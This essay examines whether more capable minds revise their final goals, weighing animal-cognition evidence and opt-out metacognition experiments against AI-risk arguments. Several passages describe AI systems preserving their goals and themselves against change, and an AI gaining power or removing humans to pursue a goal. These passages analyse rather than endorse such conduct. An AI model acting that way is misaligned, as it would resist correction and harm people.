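# What comparative animal cognition shows about capability and the ability to revise one's own goals

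## The question, its terms and what would count as a law

Comparative cognition is the study of the processes behind behaviour in different animal species, including humans. Its researchers test what animals can perceive, remember and work out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Cognition* describes their aim as finding out which mechanisms operate in which species, how those mechanisms evolved and what they are for. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have used comparisons between species to try to predict what a machine far more capable than any person would do with the goals its makers gave it.

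The argument is roughly as follows. People sometimes question whether they are pursuing the right things in life. Other animals, which are less capable, seem to do this less or not at all. So a mind more capable than a human's should do it more, and should sometimes change its goals as a result. Designers who give a machine good goals would like it to keep them, while anyone who fears a machine with bad goals might hope that it would reconsider and abandon them.

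The mathematician Häggström (2021) gives the shortest statement of the inference in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. He remarks that people seem more prone than "cognitively lesser animals" to look at their lives from outside, and that "extrapolating wildly to higher intelligence levels" might suggest that a superintelligent AI would do so even more. He does not rely on this inference. He calls the matter an open question and adds that the answer may depend on features of the AI that its designers can vary freely.

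In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, the physicist Tegmark (2014) relies more heavily on the inference. He observes that people become much more intelligent as they grow up and do not always keep their childhood goals. He knows of no evidence that goals stop changing above some level of intelligence, and sees hints that readiness to change them "correlates rather than anticorrelates with intelligence". He also points to contraception, by which people knowingly defeat the reproductive goal that their genes "gave" them. Other writers go further and treat questioning goals as a product of intelligence itself.

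In *The Evolution of Agency*, the comparative psychologist Tomasello sorts the ancestors of humans into four types of agent: goal-directed early vertebrates, intentional early mammals, rational early apes, and early humans, who came to act as agents together. In *How to make artificial agents more like natural agents* (2025), he recommends that people who want to build human-like AI study this sequence. This is design advice, not a forecast that greater capability will bring the later forms of agency. The four types also all come from the one evolutionary line that leads to humans, so they provide only a single history to extrapolate from.

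### The terms

Capability means how well an agent solves problems across many kinds of task. Researchers estimate it in animals from batteries of tests or brain measurements, and in AI systems from benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored problems. The definition has to exclude reflection on one's own goals, because otherwise no experiment could test whether capability and reflection go together. Häggström is answering two philosophers, Müller and Cannon, who count reasoning about ethics and about one's own goals as part of general intelligence. On their usage, an agent that never examined its goals would fall short of full intelligence by definition.

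A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues as a means. Capable agents drop and adopt instrumental goals all the time, since working out which ones serve the final goal is, as Häggström puts it, a hallmark of intelligence. The dispute is about final goals, and it bears on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal.

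Metacognition means monitoring one's own knowledge, memory or reasoning and acting on what the monitoring shows. A student uses it when she skips an exam question because she can tell she has forgotten the answer. Some philosophers use a narrower definition that requires thoughts about thoughts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, José Bermúdez denies that animals have such thoughts. Under the broader definition, experiments can test whether animals have metacognition.

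The human side of the comparison needs care too. The philosopher Cameron Buckner coined "anthropofabulation" for the error of measuring animals against an exaggerated picture of human thought. The first premise of the inference from animals to AI is open to this error, because it still has to be found out how often people really examine their final goals rather than just talk as if they did.

### Four kinds of goal change

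Suppose a woman eats a steak every Friday, for no purpose beyond enjoying it.

If a shopper's butcher closes and she goes to another across town, she has changed her means but not her goal. Even bacteria do something similar. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) describes how a bacterium that senses a falling concentration of food changes direction until it is heading towards the food again.

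Or she eats a bad steak and is sick all night. The next Friday the thought of steak nauseates her, so she cooks something else. Being sick has made her value the outcome less, without her forming any opinion about how she ought to live.

Or she wants the steak as much as ever but skips it because she would like to arrive hungry at a wedding feast on Saturday. She overrides her desire for the steak now in favor of her desire to enjoy the feast later. She already had both desires, and she will eat steak again next week.

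Or nothing about the steak or her calendar has changed, but she thinks about how much of her week she has built around the pleasure of eating meat, judges that it does not deserve that place, and so gives it up. This is reflective goal revision, in which an agent judges one of its own standing goals and changes it because of that judgement.

All four are cases of goal flexibility, a term that covers any change in what an agent pursues, or how it pursues it, when its needs, information or prospects change. In three of them an observer sees the same thing, a woman who buys no steak on Friday. The three cases differ in what would lead the woman to buy steak again. The one who had been sick would buy it if the nausea faded. The patient one would buy it that evening if the wedding were cancelled. The one who revised her goal would still abstain after either change, though an argument that defeated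 her reasons might persuade her to eat steak again.

Some cases are still hard to classify. Perhaps she had always cared about animals and only now connected them with what she eats. Then an older goal has taken priority over a newer one, and a sceptic could classify her change as overriding a present want, on the scale of a lifetime. The boundary between overriding a want and revising a goal is the least sharp of all.

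Sorted this way, Tegmark's examples look weaker. A child who wanted to drive trains and becomes an adult who wants a family may have judged driving trains an unworthy goal, but puberty and boredom would produce the same change. Contraception is an even weaker example. Tegmark says that people feel loyal only to their emotional preferences, not to the genetic goal behind them. If so, a couple who use contraceptives have kept their own final goals and found a better way to serve them.

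### From capability to metacognition, and from metacognition to goals

The claimed link assumes that capability brings metacognition and that metacognition brings reflective goal revision. Evidence for one of these steps is not evidence for the other.

The student in the exam shows why. Her self-monitoring can be right or wrong, because either she has forgotten the answer or she has not, and her marks depend on telling which. Natural selection can therefore favour this sort of monitoring, practice can improve it and an experimenter can score it. If she asks whether she ought to want the degree, however, there is no mark scheme for her answer. She will have to judge it by other things she cares about, or by moral truths if there are any, and knowing what she has forgotten gives her neither. Skipping the exam question also served a goal she already had. An agent that knew its own ignorance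 perfectly would be better at getting what it wants, but it might never ask whether to want it.

Thomas Nagel raised a version of this difficulty in *Universality and the reflective self*, a commentary on Christine Korsgaard. In Nagel's summary, Korsgaard starts from the idea that people, unlike other animals, can turn their attention to their own desires and beliefs and to how these were formed. Nagel asks why the reflective self then has to decide anything, rather than passively observe what the rest of the person believes and does. Such an observer would lack what Korsgaard (2010), in *Reflections on the Evolution of Morality*, calls normative self-government, the capacity to be moved to do something by the thought that one ought to do it. She believes that non-rational animals lack it too. Reflective goal revision requires an agent both to see its desire and to be moved by its own verdict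 on it.

Heylighen describes a kind of system that might be capable without being able to revise its own goals. He argues that among organisms, value systems have grown more complex along with intelligence, up to the conscious choice of goals in humans and probably other mammals. In his view, large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, break this pattern. They appear to have some metacognition, since they can reason about their earlier answers and correct them, but they have no goals of their own to revise because they neither maintain themselves nor evolved to survive. His argument rests on how LLMs come into being, not on tests of their behavior, and he allows that their apparent self-knowledge may be confabulation. He also gives an older, safer example. Programmers in the 1980s were already writing software that tracked and examined its own reasoning, and there is no need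 to suppose that it questioned its purpose.

There is also a statistical reason not to infer too quickly that capability and goal revision rise together. Suppose that across some set of species capability correlates with metacognition at 0.6, and metacognition correlates with goal revision at 0.6. Capability and goal revision could still be negatively correlated. If the two known correlations are *a* and *b*, the third can lie anywhere between *ab* − √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)) and *ab* + √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)), which here means from −0.28 to 1. Two positive correlations guarantee that the third is positive only when *a*² + *b*² exceeds 1, so two equal correlations would each have to be above about 0.71. Behavioural measures across species will seldom correlate that strongly.

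### A law, a threshold or a tendency

"More capable minds revise their goals more" could be a claim of very different strengths.

Taken as a strict law, the claim means that any agent more capable than another is also more inclined to revise its goals. One clear counterexample would refute it, such as a clever species, person or machine that revises its goals less than a less clever one. Clear counterexamples are hard to find, partly because an animal can fail a test through lack of interest, so failure doesn't show that it lacks the ability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Elliott Sober has also complained that comparative psychologists start by assuming that humans and animals use different mechanisms, and then treat wrongly crediting an animal with an ability as a worse mistake than overlooking one. Häggström's remark about design already counts against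 the strict law, because the law fails if designers can build equally capable systems that differ in how much they reflect.

Darwin made an older claim, which involves a threshold. He held that any animal with strong social instincts was bound to acquire a moral sense once its intellect had developed about as far as the human one, in a passage that Mihailov quotes when discussing Korsgaard. Applied to goals, the idea predicts plenty of reflective revision above the threshold and little or none below it, however much the animals below it differ in capability. A smooth gradient among animals far below the threshold would refute the claim, and so would agents well above it that lack the trait. Such claims have content only if someone fixes the threshold beforehand, because otherwise anyone can raise it after each failure. If humans are the only species above it, the animal kingdom also provides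 only one positive case, and humans differ from other animals in language and culture as well as in capability. Darwin's version also requires strong social instincts, so intellect alone does not meet his condition.

The weakest reading, which follows Tegmark's wording, is a statistical tendency for more capable agents to revise their goals more on average, with exceptions in both directions. No single animal could refute this, but a large sample with no correlation would, as would a correlation that disappeared once researchers controlled for similarities that related species inherit from common ancestors. A tendency is the easiest of these claims to defend but the least useful for forecasting, because it can only shift the odds for a given machine, and only if that machine resembles the population in which researchers found the tendency.

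### When a pattern among species is lawlike

Even if the pattern held among animals without exception, it might still be an accident. Philosophers of science often compare the claim that no solid sphere of enriched uranium is a hundred metres across with the same claim about gold. Both are presumably true, but uranium has a critical mass that rules out such a sphere, whereas nothing known about gold does. Only the claim about uranium therefore supports a prediction about spheres that nobody has yet tried to make. Forecasting AI from animals requires a regularity like the one about uranium.

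Beatty (1995), in *The Evolutionary Contingency Thesis*, uses the comparison to argue that biology has no laws of its own, because every distinctively biological generalisation describes an outcome of evolution that could have been otherwise. In a weak sense, these outcomes are contingent because circumstances change and selection may undo what it once made general. In a stronger sense, they are contingent because evolution can reach different outcomes from the same starting point under the same pressures, since mutations arise by chance and most problems have more than one solution. His example is Bergmann's rule, that within a species of warm-blooded vertebrate, the races in colder climates tend to be larger. A large body has less surface for its bulk and so loses heat more slowly. But the rule has many exceptions, because thicker fur or a burrow also reduces heat loss. By the same reasoning,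 reflecting on one's goals may be one of several ways to cope with a changeable world. Faster learning, a richer set of drives or copying one's neighbours might work equally well, and the human lineage may have arrived at reflection by chance.

Sober replied in 1997 that a contingent rule can always become part of a larger one that is not contingent: given historical conditions *I*, if *P* then *Q*. Mitchell (1997), in *Pragmatic Laws*, finds no error in the logic but thinks it hides what matters. Laws in physics also depend on historical conditions. Fourier's law of heat conduction requires that the universe has not reached thermal equilibrium, a condition that arguably goes back to its first three minutes and is very unlikely to lapse. The conditions behind a biological rule are more tangled and far less stable. Mitchell would therefore place generalisations on scales, according to how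 stable their conditions are and how strongly those conditions fix the result, instead of sorting them into laws and accidents. Beatty himself grants that contingency comes in degrees. Mitchell's approach seems more useful for the question about goals, because it directs attention to the conditions on which any link between capability and goal revision in animals depends, and to whether those conditions also hold for a trained system.

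Knowing the mechanism behind a regularity would do much to settle whether it is a law. *Laws of biological design*, a reply to Beatty, offers the shells of spherical viruses as a counterexample to his thesis. They consist of 60*T* subunits, where *T* = *h*² + *hk* + *k*² and *h* and *k* are whole numbers, and this holds even if it was an accident that spherical viruses ever arose. Geometry limits the possible numbers of subunits, much as critical mass limits the size of a lump of uranium. The equivalent for goals would be a demonstration that no agent can be good at many kinds of task without judging its own final goals, which would make the evidence from animals largely unnecessary.

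Failing that, the best evidence is convergence, the separate evolution of a similar trait in distantly related lineages. Powell and Mariscal (2015), in *Convergent evolution as natural experiment*, explain why counting cases misleads. *Anolis* lizards on different Caribbean islands have repeatedly evolved the same set of body forms, but this may be because they all started with similar developmental machinery. Insects and spiders have evolved to mimic ants more than seventy times, but this doesn't show what would evolve in a world without ants. Image-forming eyes are stronger evidence because they arose separately in groups as distantly related as vertebrates and molluscs, although a shared gene, *Pax-6*, helps trigger eye development in distant lineages.

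Powell and Mariscal grade such cases by how specific the repeated trait is, how independent its origins are and how widely its preconditions occur. "Flexible behaviour" is too vague to be strong evidence, but revising a final goal because of a judgement about it would be specific enough. Because independent origins matter, a few well-attested cases in birds or octopuses would outweigh many in monkeys and apes.

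The main difficulty in applying a convergent pattern from animals to AI is how broadly its preconditions hold. According to Powell and Mariscal, such a pattern holds only where its most limiting condition is met. Flowers specialised for pollination by beetles have evolved more than twenty times, but only where there were beetles. Every animal lineage is a product of natural selection and has a body to keep alive, which on Heylighen's account is where values come from. If goal revision depends on that, even ten independent origins among animals would be little evidence about AI. Comparisons among animals can't test whether it does, because all animals have such a body.

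## Arguments about whether capable agents would revise their goals

Some writers on AI have argued for positions close to the claim that capable agents always protect their final goals, and others for positions close to the claim that such agents must judge those goals. A proof of either claim would settle the question. Some of the premises in these arguments are claims about minds that experiments on animals could support or undermine.

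### What the orthogonality thesis claims

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis (2012, quoted in Müller and Cannon's 2021 paper *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*) holds that intelligence and final goals are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely ...". This means that nearly any level of intelligence could be combined with nearly any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly the ability to work out how to achieve a goal, whatever the goal is.

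The thesis concerns which agents are possible, not which are likely. Engine power and paint colour are orthogonal in the same sense, because a manufacturer can paint any car any colour. This would be true even if nearly every fast car on the road were red, so that speed was good evidence of colour. Similarly, finding that cleverer species have different goals from duller ones, or revise their goals more, would not refute the thesis.

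Defenders of the orthogonality thesis accept that it doesn't make all goals equally likely. *Orthogonality*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, grants that any method of growing AIs will make some preferences easier to instil than others. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, the philosopher Leonard Dung points out that the thesis would technically still hold even if a superintelligence were very likely to have good goals. He allows that this would go against the spirit of the thesis and weaken the case for worrying about AI.

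Taken literally, the orthogonality thesis is false. An agent that wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long, and an agent that took five years to check what its goal was could not function. *General purpose intelligence* therefore defends a narrower claim, that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal that is simple enough to use and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence. The essay also sets aside how goals and intelligence change over time. Its claim would hold even if some capable agents revised their goals every week, as long as other capable agents with those goals were possible.

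To refute the narrower claim, someone would have to show that there is a goal no efficient agent could have, whether the agent came from evolution, training or a million years of determined human effort. A survey of species could not show this, because a clever animal with a peculiar goal might still be possible even if every clever animal surveyed had ordinary goals. Finding one such animal would show that the combination is possible.

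### Two kinds of intelligence

Müller and Cannon are interested in the thesis that any level of intelligence can go with any goals because it is a premise in an argument that AI threatens human survival. The other premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. Together, the premises imply that such an AI might have goals that lead to human extinction. Müller and Cannon accept both premises but think that "intelligence" means something different in each.

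The premise about losing control concerns what Müller and Cannon call general intelligence. A superintelligence in this sense is a mind like a human one but far better in virtually every domain. The other premise, the orthogonality thesis, concerns what they call instrumental intelligence, which is only the ability to find good means to a given goal. If both premises are about general intelligence, the orthogonality thesis looks doubtful, because people can reflect on and revise their goals, and a mind that outperforms people at everything should be able to do so too. If both are about instrumental intelligence, it is hard to see where the danger comes from. Programs such as AlphaZero already play Go and chess better than any human, but they have no information about the world beyond the board.

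A chess program would have to step outside the frame of the game to become dangerous, for instance by working out that it would win more often with more computing power or with no humans in its way. Müller and Cannon think that this ability to move between narrower and wider frames is part of general intelligence. If a program can realise that it cannot win once someone has turned it off, they see no reason why it could not also realise that some things matter more than winning.

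They illustrate the difference with an army. A foot soldier looks for good ways to carry out his orders, whereas a general has to keep working out what the problem is, and may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. But the general who gives up a battle is dropping an instrumental goal to serve her final goal of winning the war. The example would support their conclusion only if she also asked whether the war was worth winning. Their other example, an adult who lets a child win at chess, has the same weakness, since the adult presumably wanted the child to enjoy the game all along.

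Studies of animals could help show whether shifting frames and judging final goals are one ability or two. If they are one, species that readily abandon a failing approach and see the problem afresh should also show some sign of judging their final goals. Finding a species that excelled at shifting frames but showed no sign of judging its final goals, on tests sensitive enough to detect it, would suggest that the two abilities are separate.

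Häggström gives a different reason why a program's realisations would stop where they do. A superintelligent Go player could certainly consider whether killing all humans has negative utility, but considering a claim does not mean accepting it. Greater intelligence does not make anyone more likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese. If utility means games of Go won, killing everyone without changing the number of wins has a utility of exactly zero, so the program would reject the claim as false on its own understanding of utility.

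### Whether reflection would change a final goal

Müller and Cannon list four ways in which a generally intelligent agent might fail to improve its goals. It might be unable to reflect on them, be able to reflect but never do so, reflect but never revise them, or revise them but not act on the new ones. They reject all four because people do sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly.

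Häggström agrees that a superintelligence could reflect, since by definition it can do whatever humans can. He also dismisses the possibility of an agent that revises its goals without acting on the new ones, because he defines an AI's goal as whatever the AI acts to achieve. Both replies follow from definitions, so they do not carry over to animals. A rat may be unable to think about its goals. People can decide against a goal and still act on it, as when a smoker decides to quit and then lights another cigarette.

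Häggström leaves open how often an AI would reflect on its final goals. His main argument is that reflection would rarely change them. Imagine an AI whose only final goal is to make paperclips, and suppose that something prompts it to wonder whether it should preserve ecosystems instead. To compare the two goals it needs a standard, and the only standard it has is the number of paperclips. Let *U* be the number of paperclips and *V* the health of ecosystems. The AI will adopt *V* as its goal only if

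E[*U* | adopt *V*] > E[*U* | keep *U*],

where E stands for the amount it expects. The good that either choice would do for ecosystems plays no part in the comparison. An AI devoted to ecosystems would make few paperclips, so the AI keeps the goal it has. Bostrom and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro therefore count goal preservation as an instrumental goal that almost any sufficiently intelligent agent would adopt, along with self-preservation and acquiring resources. If they are right, greater capability could make goal revision rarer, because a more capable agent would see more clearly what it stood to lose by it.

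Häggström allows some exceptions. In one of his examples, a more powerful AI captures the paperclip maker, reads its code and orders it to adopt ecosystem preservation as its goal. The captor threatens to smash it and destroy every paperclip within reach if it refuses, and promises to build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it obeys. The paperclip maker rewrites its final goal because it calculates that obeying will lead to more paperclips, not because it has found anything wrong with wanting them.

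He would also expect goals to change if objective moral truths existed, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and knowing them compelled the agent to act on them. He calls this combination a tall order and is sceptical of it, but does not rule it out. Dung doubts that even this would help, because he thinks the supposed link between moral judgement and motivation is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. If a superintelligence said that killing is wrong and then killed everyone without hesitation, philosophers who believe in the link would conclude that it had not sincerely judged killing to be wrong, but everyone would still be dead. Experiments on animals have no bearing on whether moral truths exist.

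Animal studies bear on the assumption that an agent has one clear final goal. An animal wants food, safety, warmth and mates, and it often cannot have them all. When two goals conflict, an agent might be able to judge one by the other, without a standard outside all its goals. Müller and Cannon mention such conflicts as a common occasion for human reflection. But having several goals is not enough to escape Häggström's argument. If an agent has fixed rates of exchange among its goals, their weighted total works like a single goal and, by Häggström's argument, it has a reason to protect the weights. Only an agent that has not settled how much its goals matter relative to one another can escape the argument this way. Experiments that make animals choose between different rewards can show how stable those rates are, though unstable choices might reflect only changes in appetite.

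The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a highly intelligent AI that maximises paperclips could not come to see that something else had more fundamental value. Häggström answered that an AI that did so could never have had the goal of maximising paperclips. Its goal must have been something like making paperclips until it found a worthier thing to do. The problem is that whenever a person or an animal seems to give up a final goal, someone can say in the same way that the change served a deeper one. Häggström admits that his answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that stable final goals are possible. A fair test on animals would have to identify the final goal beforehand, perhaps from what the animal keeps working for when it gains nothing else by doing so.

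Defenders of goal preservation also have to explain why people seem to revise their final goals. Dung suggests that human final goals may be basic biological drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody gives up on reflection. But then nearly everything else people care about would be a means of staying alive, which is hard to believe of, for example, someone who loves number theory. He also suggests that training may fix an AI's goals by a process independent of its intelligence, whereas in humans goals and intelligence may be connected. If so, even if people do revise their final goals, that could be weak evidence about what AIs would do.

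Häggström attributes human flexibility to confusion. In his view, people don't clearly know what their final goals are, if they have any, so they try one after another and are easily influenced by those around them. A paperclip maker that knows exactly what it wants has no reason to do this. His explanation predicts that agents who understand their own wants better will change their goals less. The opposite prediction follows if capability brings metacognition and metacognition brings goal revision. Comparisons between species or between people could in principle test these predictions, but metacognition experiments mostly measure how well a subject monitors its memory or perception, not its wants.

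### Frankfurt's wanton

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave an influential account of what it takes to reflect on one's goals. He distinguishes first-order desires, which are desires to do something, from second-order desires, which are desires to have or lack certain desires. A man who wants a cigarette has a first-order desire, and if he wishes he didn't want it, he also has a second-order one. Frankfurt calls a creature a wanton if it has first-order desires but does not care which of them moves it to act. One drug addict may hate his craving and struggle against it. Another with the same craving may never consider whether he would rather be without it, and he is a wanton even if he is good at planning how to get his next dose.

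In *Taking Ourselves Seriously and Getting It Right*, Frankfurt (2005) says that people can respond to their own desires because they can divide their consciousness and observe it as if from a distance. He thinks probably only humans can do this, and he puts small children in the same category as nonhuman animals. He sharply distinguishes this ability from intelligence. In his view, an insect that dodges a swatting hand behaves intelligently, because it keeps adjusting its movements to the situation, but it does not reason or deliberate.

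If Frankfurt is right, no nonhuman animal can revise its goals, so that ability should not increase from insects to apes. But he reports no experiments, and he says only "probably," so evidence could change the conclusion. Part of what he describes is monitoring one's own mind, and if animals turned out to monitor their own memories, they would have something like it. They might still be wantons. Evidence of second-order desires would have to be more specific, and waiting for a larger treat would not be enough.

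Frankfurt's account also gives weaker support than it may seem to for the idea that reflection changes final goals. In one of his examples, a man who loves his son feels a sudden desire to kill him. The desire revolts him, and he does all he can to shut it out. He judges it by what he already loves, much as the paperclip maker judges ecosystems by paperclips, and his deepest goal does not change. Frankfurt holds that practical reason gets its authority from love, and that people accept most of what they find in themselves without noticing. Creatures with second-order desires could therefore hold on to their deepest goals more firmly than wantons do, because they can resist impulses that threaten those goals.

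### Tomasello's stages

Frankfurt thinks an animal moved by a desire does not yet have a goal, because having a goal requires accepting the desire as one's own. Tomasello credits even early vertebrates with goals. emptywheel's *Goal-Directed Agency and Intentional Agency*, a blog summary of part of Tomasello's book, explains that he uses living lizards to represent these animals, the first stage in his account. A lizard hunting insects has to leave its hiding place, travel to the insects and pick one out. Econlib's *Cooperation Requires Large Brains*, a review of the book, describes the later stages, in which early mammals could change their strategy for reaching a goal, ancient apes could predict what other animals would do, and humans could pursue a goal jointly.

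This sequence predicts more flexible behaviour at each stage, but until the last stage the animal is flexible only in how it pursues its goals. None of these additions would let a squirrel or a chimpanzee judge that a goal was not worth having. Humans may differ because their cooperation involves agreements and norms. *Socially Normative Agency*, by emptywheel, contrasts chimpanzees hunting monkeys with young children working together. After a hunt, each chimpanzee grabs as much meat as it can, and those that took no part can join in. Children as young as three will agree to work together on a task that needs two people. The agreement gives each child a standard for judging what she wants to do that is not just another of her own wants.

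If goal revision depends on standards of this kind, then on Tomasello's account it should be confined to humans, and it would come more from how they cooperate than from their individual problem-solving ability. Its beginnings would most likely be found in species that cooperate closely, not simply in the cleverest ones. Finding it in a solitary species would count against this explanation. Comparisons with children could also help. Tomasello's later book *Agency and Cognitive Development* proposes that children become metacognitive agents at three to four years old, the age at which they also begin to learn about norms. If so, it is difficult to tell from children alone whether goal revision needs metacognition, norms or both.

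### Selection for some goals over others

Even if individual agents protect their goals, the agents that survive might have only certain goals. Häggström, following a suggestion by the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong, pictures an AI's goal as moving through a space of possible goals until it settles. Under the orthogonality thesis, it could settle almost anywhere. If there were moral truths that compelled every intelligent agent, it could settle at only one point. There might also be more than one such point, but still a limited number.

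*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a 2026 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, proposes that such a resting point exists and is intelligence itself. Its author accepts that a brilliant paperclip maker could exist, and does not expect intelligence to make AI kind. The claim is about which agents would survive competition and repeated self-improvement. A paperclip maker would have to keep its idea of a paperclip intact while its understanding of physics changed, resist improvements to its own motives, and hold off rivals that pursued power and understanding directly. The author thinks these disadvantages would add up, and that agents that valued intelligence for its own sake would eventually win.

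One commenter objected that ants have been enormously successful because they are well adapted to their surroundings, not because they are very intelligent. The author replied that ants are not competing with humans for control of the future, and that humans could change the ants' environment faster than the ants could adapt. The author was therefore measuring success by control, while the commenter was measuring it by survival and reproduction. Animal evolution gives little support to the idea that selection generally favours intelligence if success means surviving and reproducing, and the only support comes from humans if success means taking control.

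Like Tegmark, the post's author cites birth control, and adds monasteries and abstract mathematics. The author argues that general intelligence turns a primate's desire for status or exploration into something much broader. But the objection to Tegmark's example applies here too, since a physicist who works for status may only have found a new way to satisfy the same desire.

Selection can also change the goals in a population without any individual changing its own. If animals that fear snakes leave more young, fear of snakes will spread. So the post could be right about which goals spread and still give no reason to expect an AI to revise its goals on reflection. Animal evidence bears most directly on the post's claim that means become ends under selection. An example would be animals that explored when they were safe and well fed, and kept exploring when it brought them nothing.

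### Whether intelligence needs particular values

Heylighen holds that values and intelligence grew more complex together and that each depends on the other. When an animal spits out a bitter berry, its sense of taste stands in for natural selection by rejecting the berry before the poison can kill it. The psychologist Donald Campbell called such mechanisms vicarious selectors. In Heylighen's account, evolution kept adding them, including pain, fear and eventually the ability to imagine outcomes, and together they let an animal recognize what deserves its attention.

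He argues that an agent without such a filter would face too many possibilities to evaluate. A chess player has about 30 moves to choose from at each turn, and a game lasts about 60 turns, so there are roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸ (30⁶⁰) possible sequences. The real world offers far more. An agent that judged every step only by its effect on paperclips could never finish the calculation. Heylighen concludes that real intelligence needs many partly conflicting values, and that the single-minded superintelligence is a fiction.

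Unlike an observed correlation, this argument offers a reason why some combinations of intelligence and goals might not be feasible. But no agent has to examine every sequence. Chess programs play superbly with one goal because they have learned which positions are promising. Heylighen replies that such shortcuts depend on the particular problem and do not generalise easily. It is still disputed whether an agent must care about many things to notice what matters, or whether it could learn what matters and use that knowledge for a single goal. If Anyone Builds It defends the second possibility with the example of someone who has to sell tiny titanium cubes to feed a family. That person would put all their intelligence into making cubes without finding them interesting. Another mind could use the same reasoning because it ultimately wants cubes.

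Comparisons between species cannot easily settle this, because natural selection shaped the values and the intelligence of every wild animal together. Dog breeds might offer a small-scale test. Breeders have made collies keen to herd and retrievers keen to fetch. If breeds with such different desires solved unfamiliar problems about equally well, that would suggest selection can alter some goals while leaving general ability largely unchanged.

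## Experiments in which animals may decline a test

A monkey cannot say that it has forgotten something, so testing whether it knows that it has forgotten requires giving it a way to show this through its behavior. Since the 1990s, psychologists have mostly done this by letting animals decline a test. Their results bear on the step from capability to metacognition, which is the first in the argument from capability to goal revision.

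### How the design works

*When does metacognition evolve in the opt-out paradigm?* (Watson, 2024) describes letting animals decline a test as the most common way to study their metacognition. The experimenter first trains the animal on a task with right and wrong answers, such as picking out a picture it saw a minute ago, and makes some trials harder than others, for instance by lengthening the delay. A right answer earns a reward and a wrong one earns nothing. The experimenter then adds an opt-out response, which lets the animal skip the test for a smaller but certain reward. On some trials the experimenter removes this option, so the animal has to take the test.

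An animal that can tell when it has forgotten should decline hard tests more often than easy ones. It should also be more accurate on tests it chose to take than on tests it had to take. This difference in accuracy is called the chosen-forced advantage.

Suppose a monkey sees a picture and later has to find it among four. It remembers the picture on 60 trials out of 100 and guesses on the other 40, getting 10 of those right by luck. If it has to take every test, it scores 70%. Now suppose it can decline tests, and declines 32 of the 40 for which it has no memory. It takes the other 68 and gets 62 right, the 60 it remembers and 2 of the 8 it guesses, so it scores about 91%. The difference between the two scores, about 21 percentage points, is its chosen-forced advantage. A monkey that declined 32 tests at random would still score about 70% on the rest and have no advantage.

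Declining selectively also gets the monkey more food. If a correct answer earns one unit of food and declining earns half a unit, the selective monkey collects 62 + 16 = 78 units over the 100 trials. It would get 70 by never declining and about 64 by declining at random. In general, if a correct answer earns *R*, an error earns nothing and declining earns *r*, an animal gets the most food by declining whenever its chance of being right is below *r*/*R*.

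Declining hard tests more often is weak evidence by itself, because an animal could learn that it is rewarded less often after long delays. Higher accuracy on chosen tests than on forced tests with the same delay is harder to explain this way, because nothing the experimenter did distinguishes the tests the animal takes from the ones it declines.

### A dolphin, macaques and rats

The psychologist J. David Smith and his colleagues published the first well-known experiment of this kind in 1995, with one bottlenose dolphin. The dolphin heard a tone and pressed one paddle if its pitch was 2,100 hertz and another if it was lower. A third paddle let the dolphin escape into an easier trial. The dolphin pressed this paddle mostly for tones close to 2,100 hertz, which were the hardest to tell apart. People who took a similar test used their escape option in nearly the same way. However, the dolphin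 chose right after hearing the tone, so it could have learned to treat tones just below 2,100 hertz as a third kind of sound with its own paddle.

Robert Hampton's 2001 experiment with two rhesus monkeys made that explanation harder to sustain. According to Crystal (2019), in *Comparative Approaches to Metacognition*, researchers came to regard it as the gold standard. A monkey studied a clip-art picture on a touchscreen, waited, and then chose between taking a test and receiving a less preferred food for certain. It chose before any test pictures appeared, so it could not use them to judge how hard the test would be. Both monkeys were more accurate on tests they chose than on tests they were forced to take. In the results that Crystal reproduces, one monkey declined more often after longer delays, when the test was harder, and the gap between its accuracy on chosen and forced tests was also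 greatest then. Both monkeys also tended to decline when Hampton gave them no picture to study.

Macaques can do something similar with memories of the order of events. In *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events*, monkeys saw a series of images and then had to choose which of two had come first. They found this harder when few images had come between the two, and they declined those tests more often. They were again more accurate on tests they had chosen to take.

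In *Transfer of Metacognitive Skills and Hint Seeking in Monkeys* (2007), Kornell, Son and Terrace let rhesus macaques bet on their answers instead of declining. The monkeys had already learned to bet in perceptual tasks. In the new memory task, a monkey saw a series of pictures and then had to find one of them among nine. After it answered, but before it learned whether it was right, it chose between two icons. One gave it a single token for certain. The other gave it three tokens if its answer was right and took away three if it was wrong. If the monkey has a probability *p* of being right, the risky bet gains 3*p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 6*p* − 3 tokens on average, which is more than the certain token only if *p* is above two-thirds. The monkeys took the risky bet more often when they had answered correctly, and they did so from the start of the memory task, without relearning how to bet.

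In another experiment, Kornell and his colleagues let monkeys ask for hints while learning to touch pictures in a fixed order. A hint showed which picture came next, but monkeys got a less attractive reward when they used one. They asked for fewer hints as they learned the order.

The evidence from rats is weaker. In 2007 Allison Foote and Crystal adapted Hampton's design for eight rats, which had to classify a noise of two to eight seconds as short or long. The noises nearest the boundary, at about 3.6 and 4.4 seconds, were the hardest. Before the response levers appeared, a rat could poke its nose into one opening to take the test or into another to decline it. A correct answer earned six pellets and declining earned three. Five rats almost never declined, so Foote and Crystal did not count them as evidence for or against metacognition. The other three declined hard noises more often than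 easy ones, and on hard noises they were less accurate when forced to take the test than when they chose to take it.

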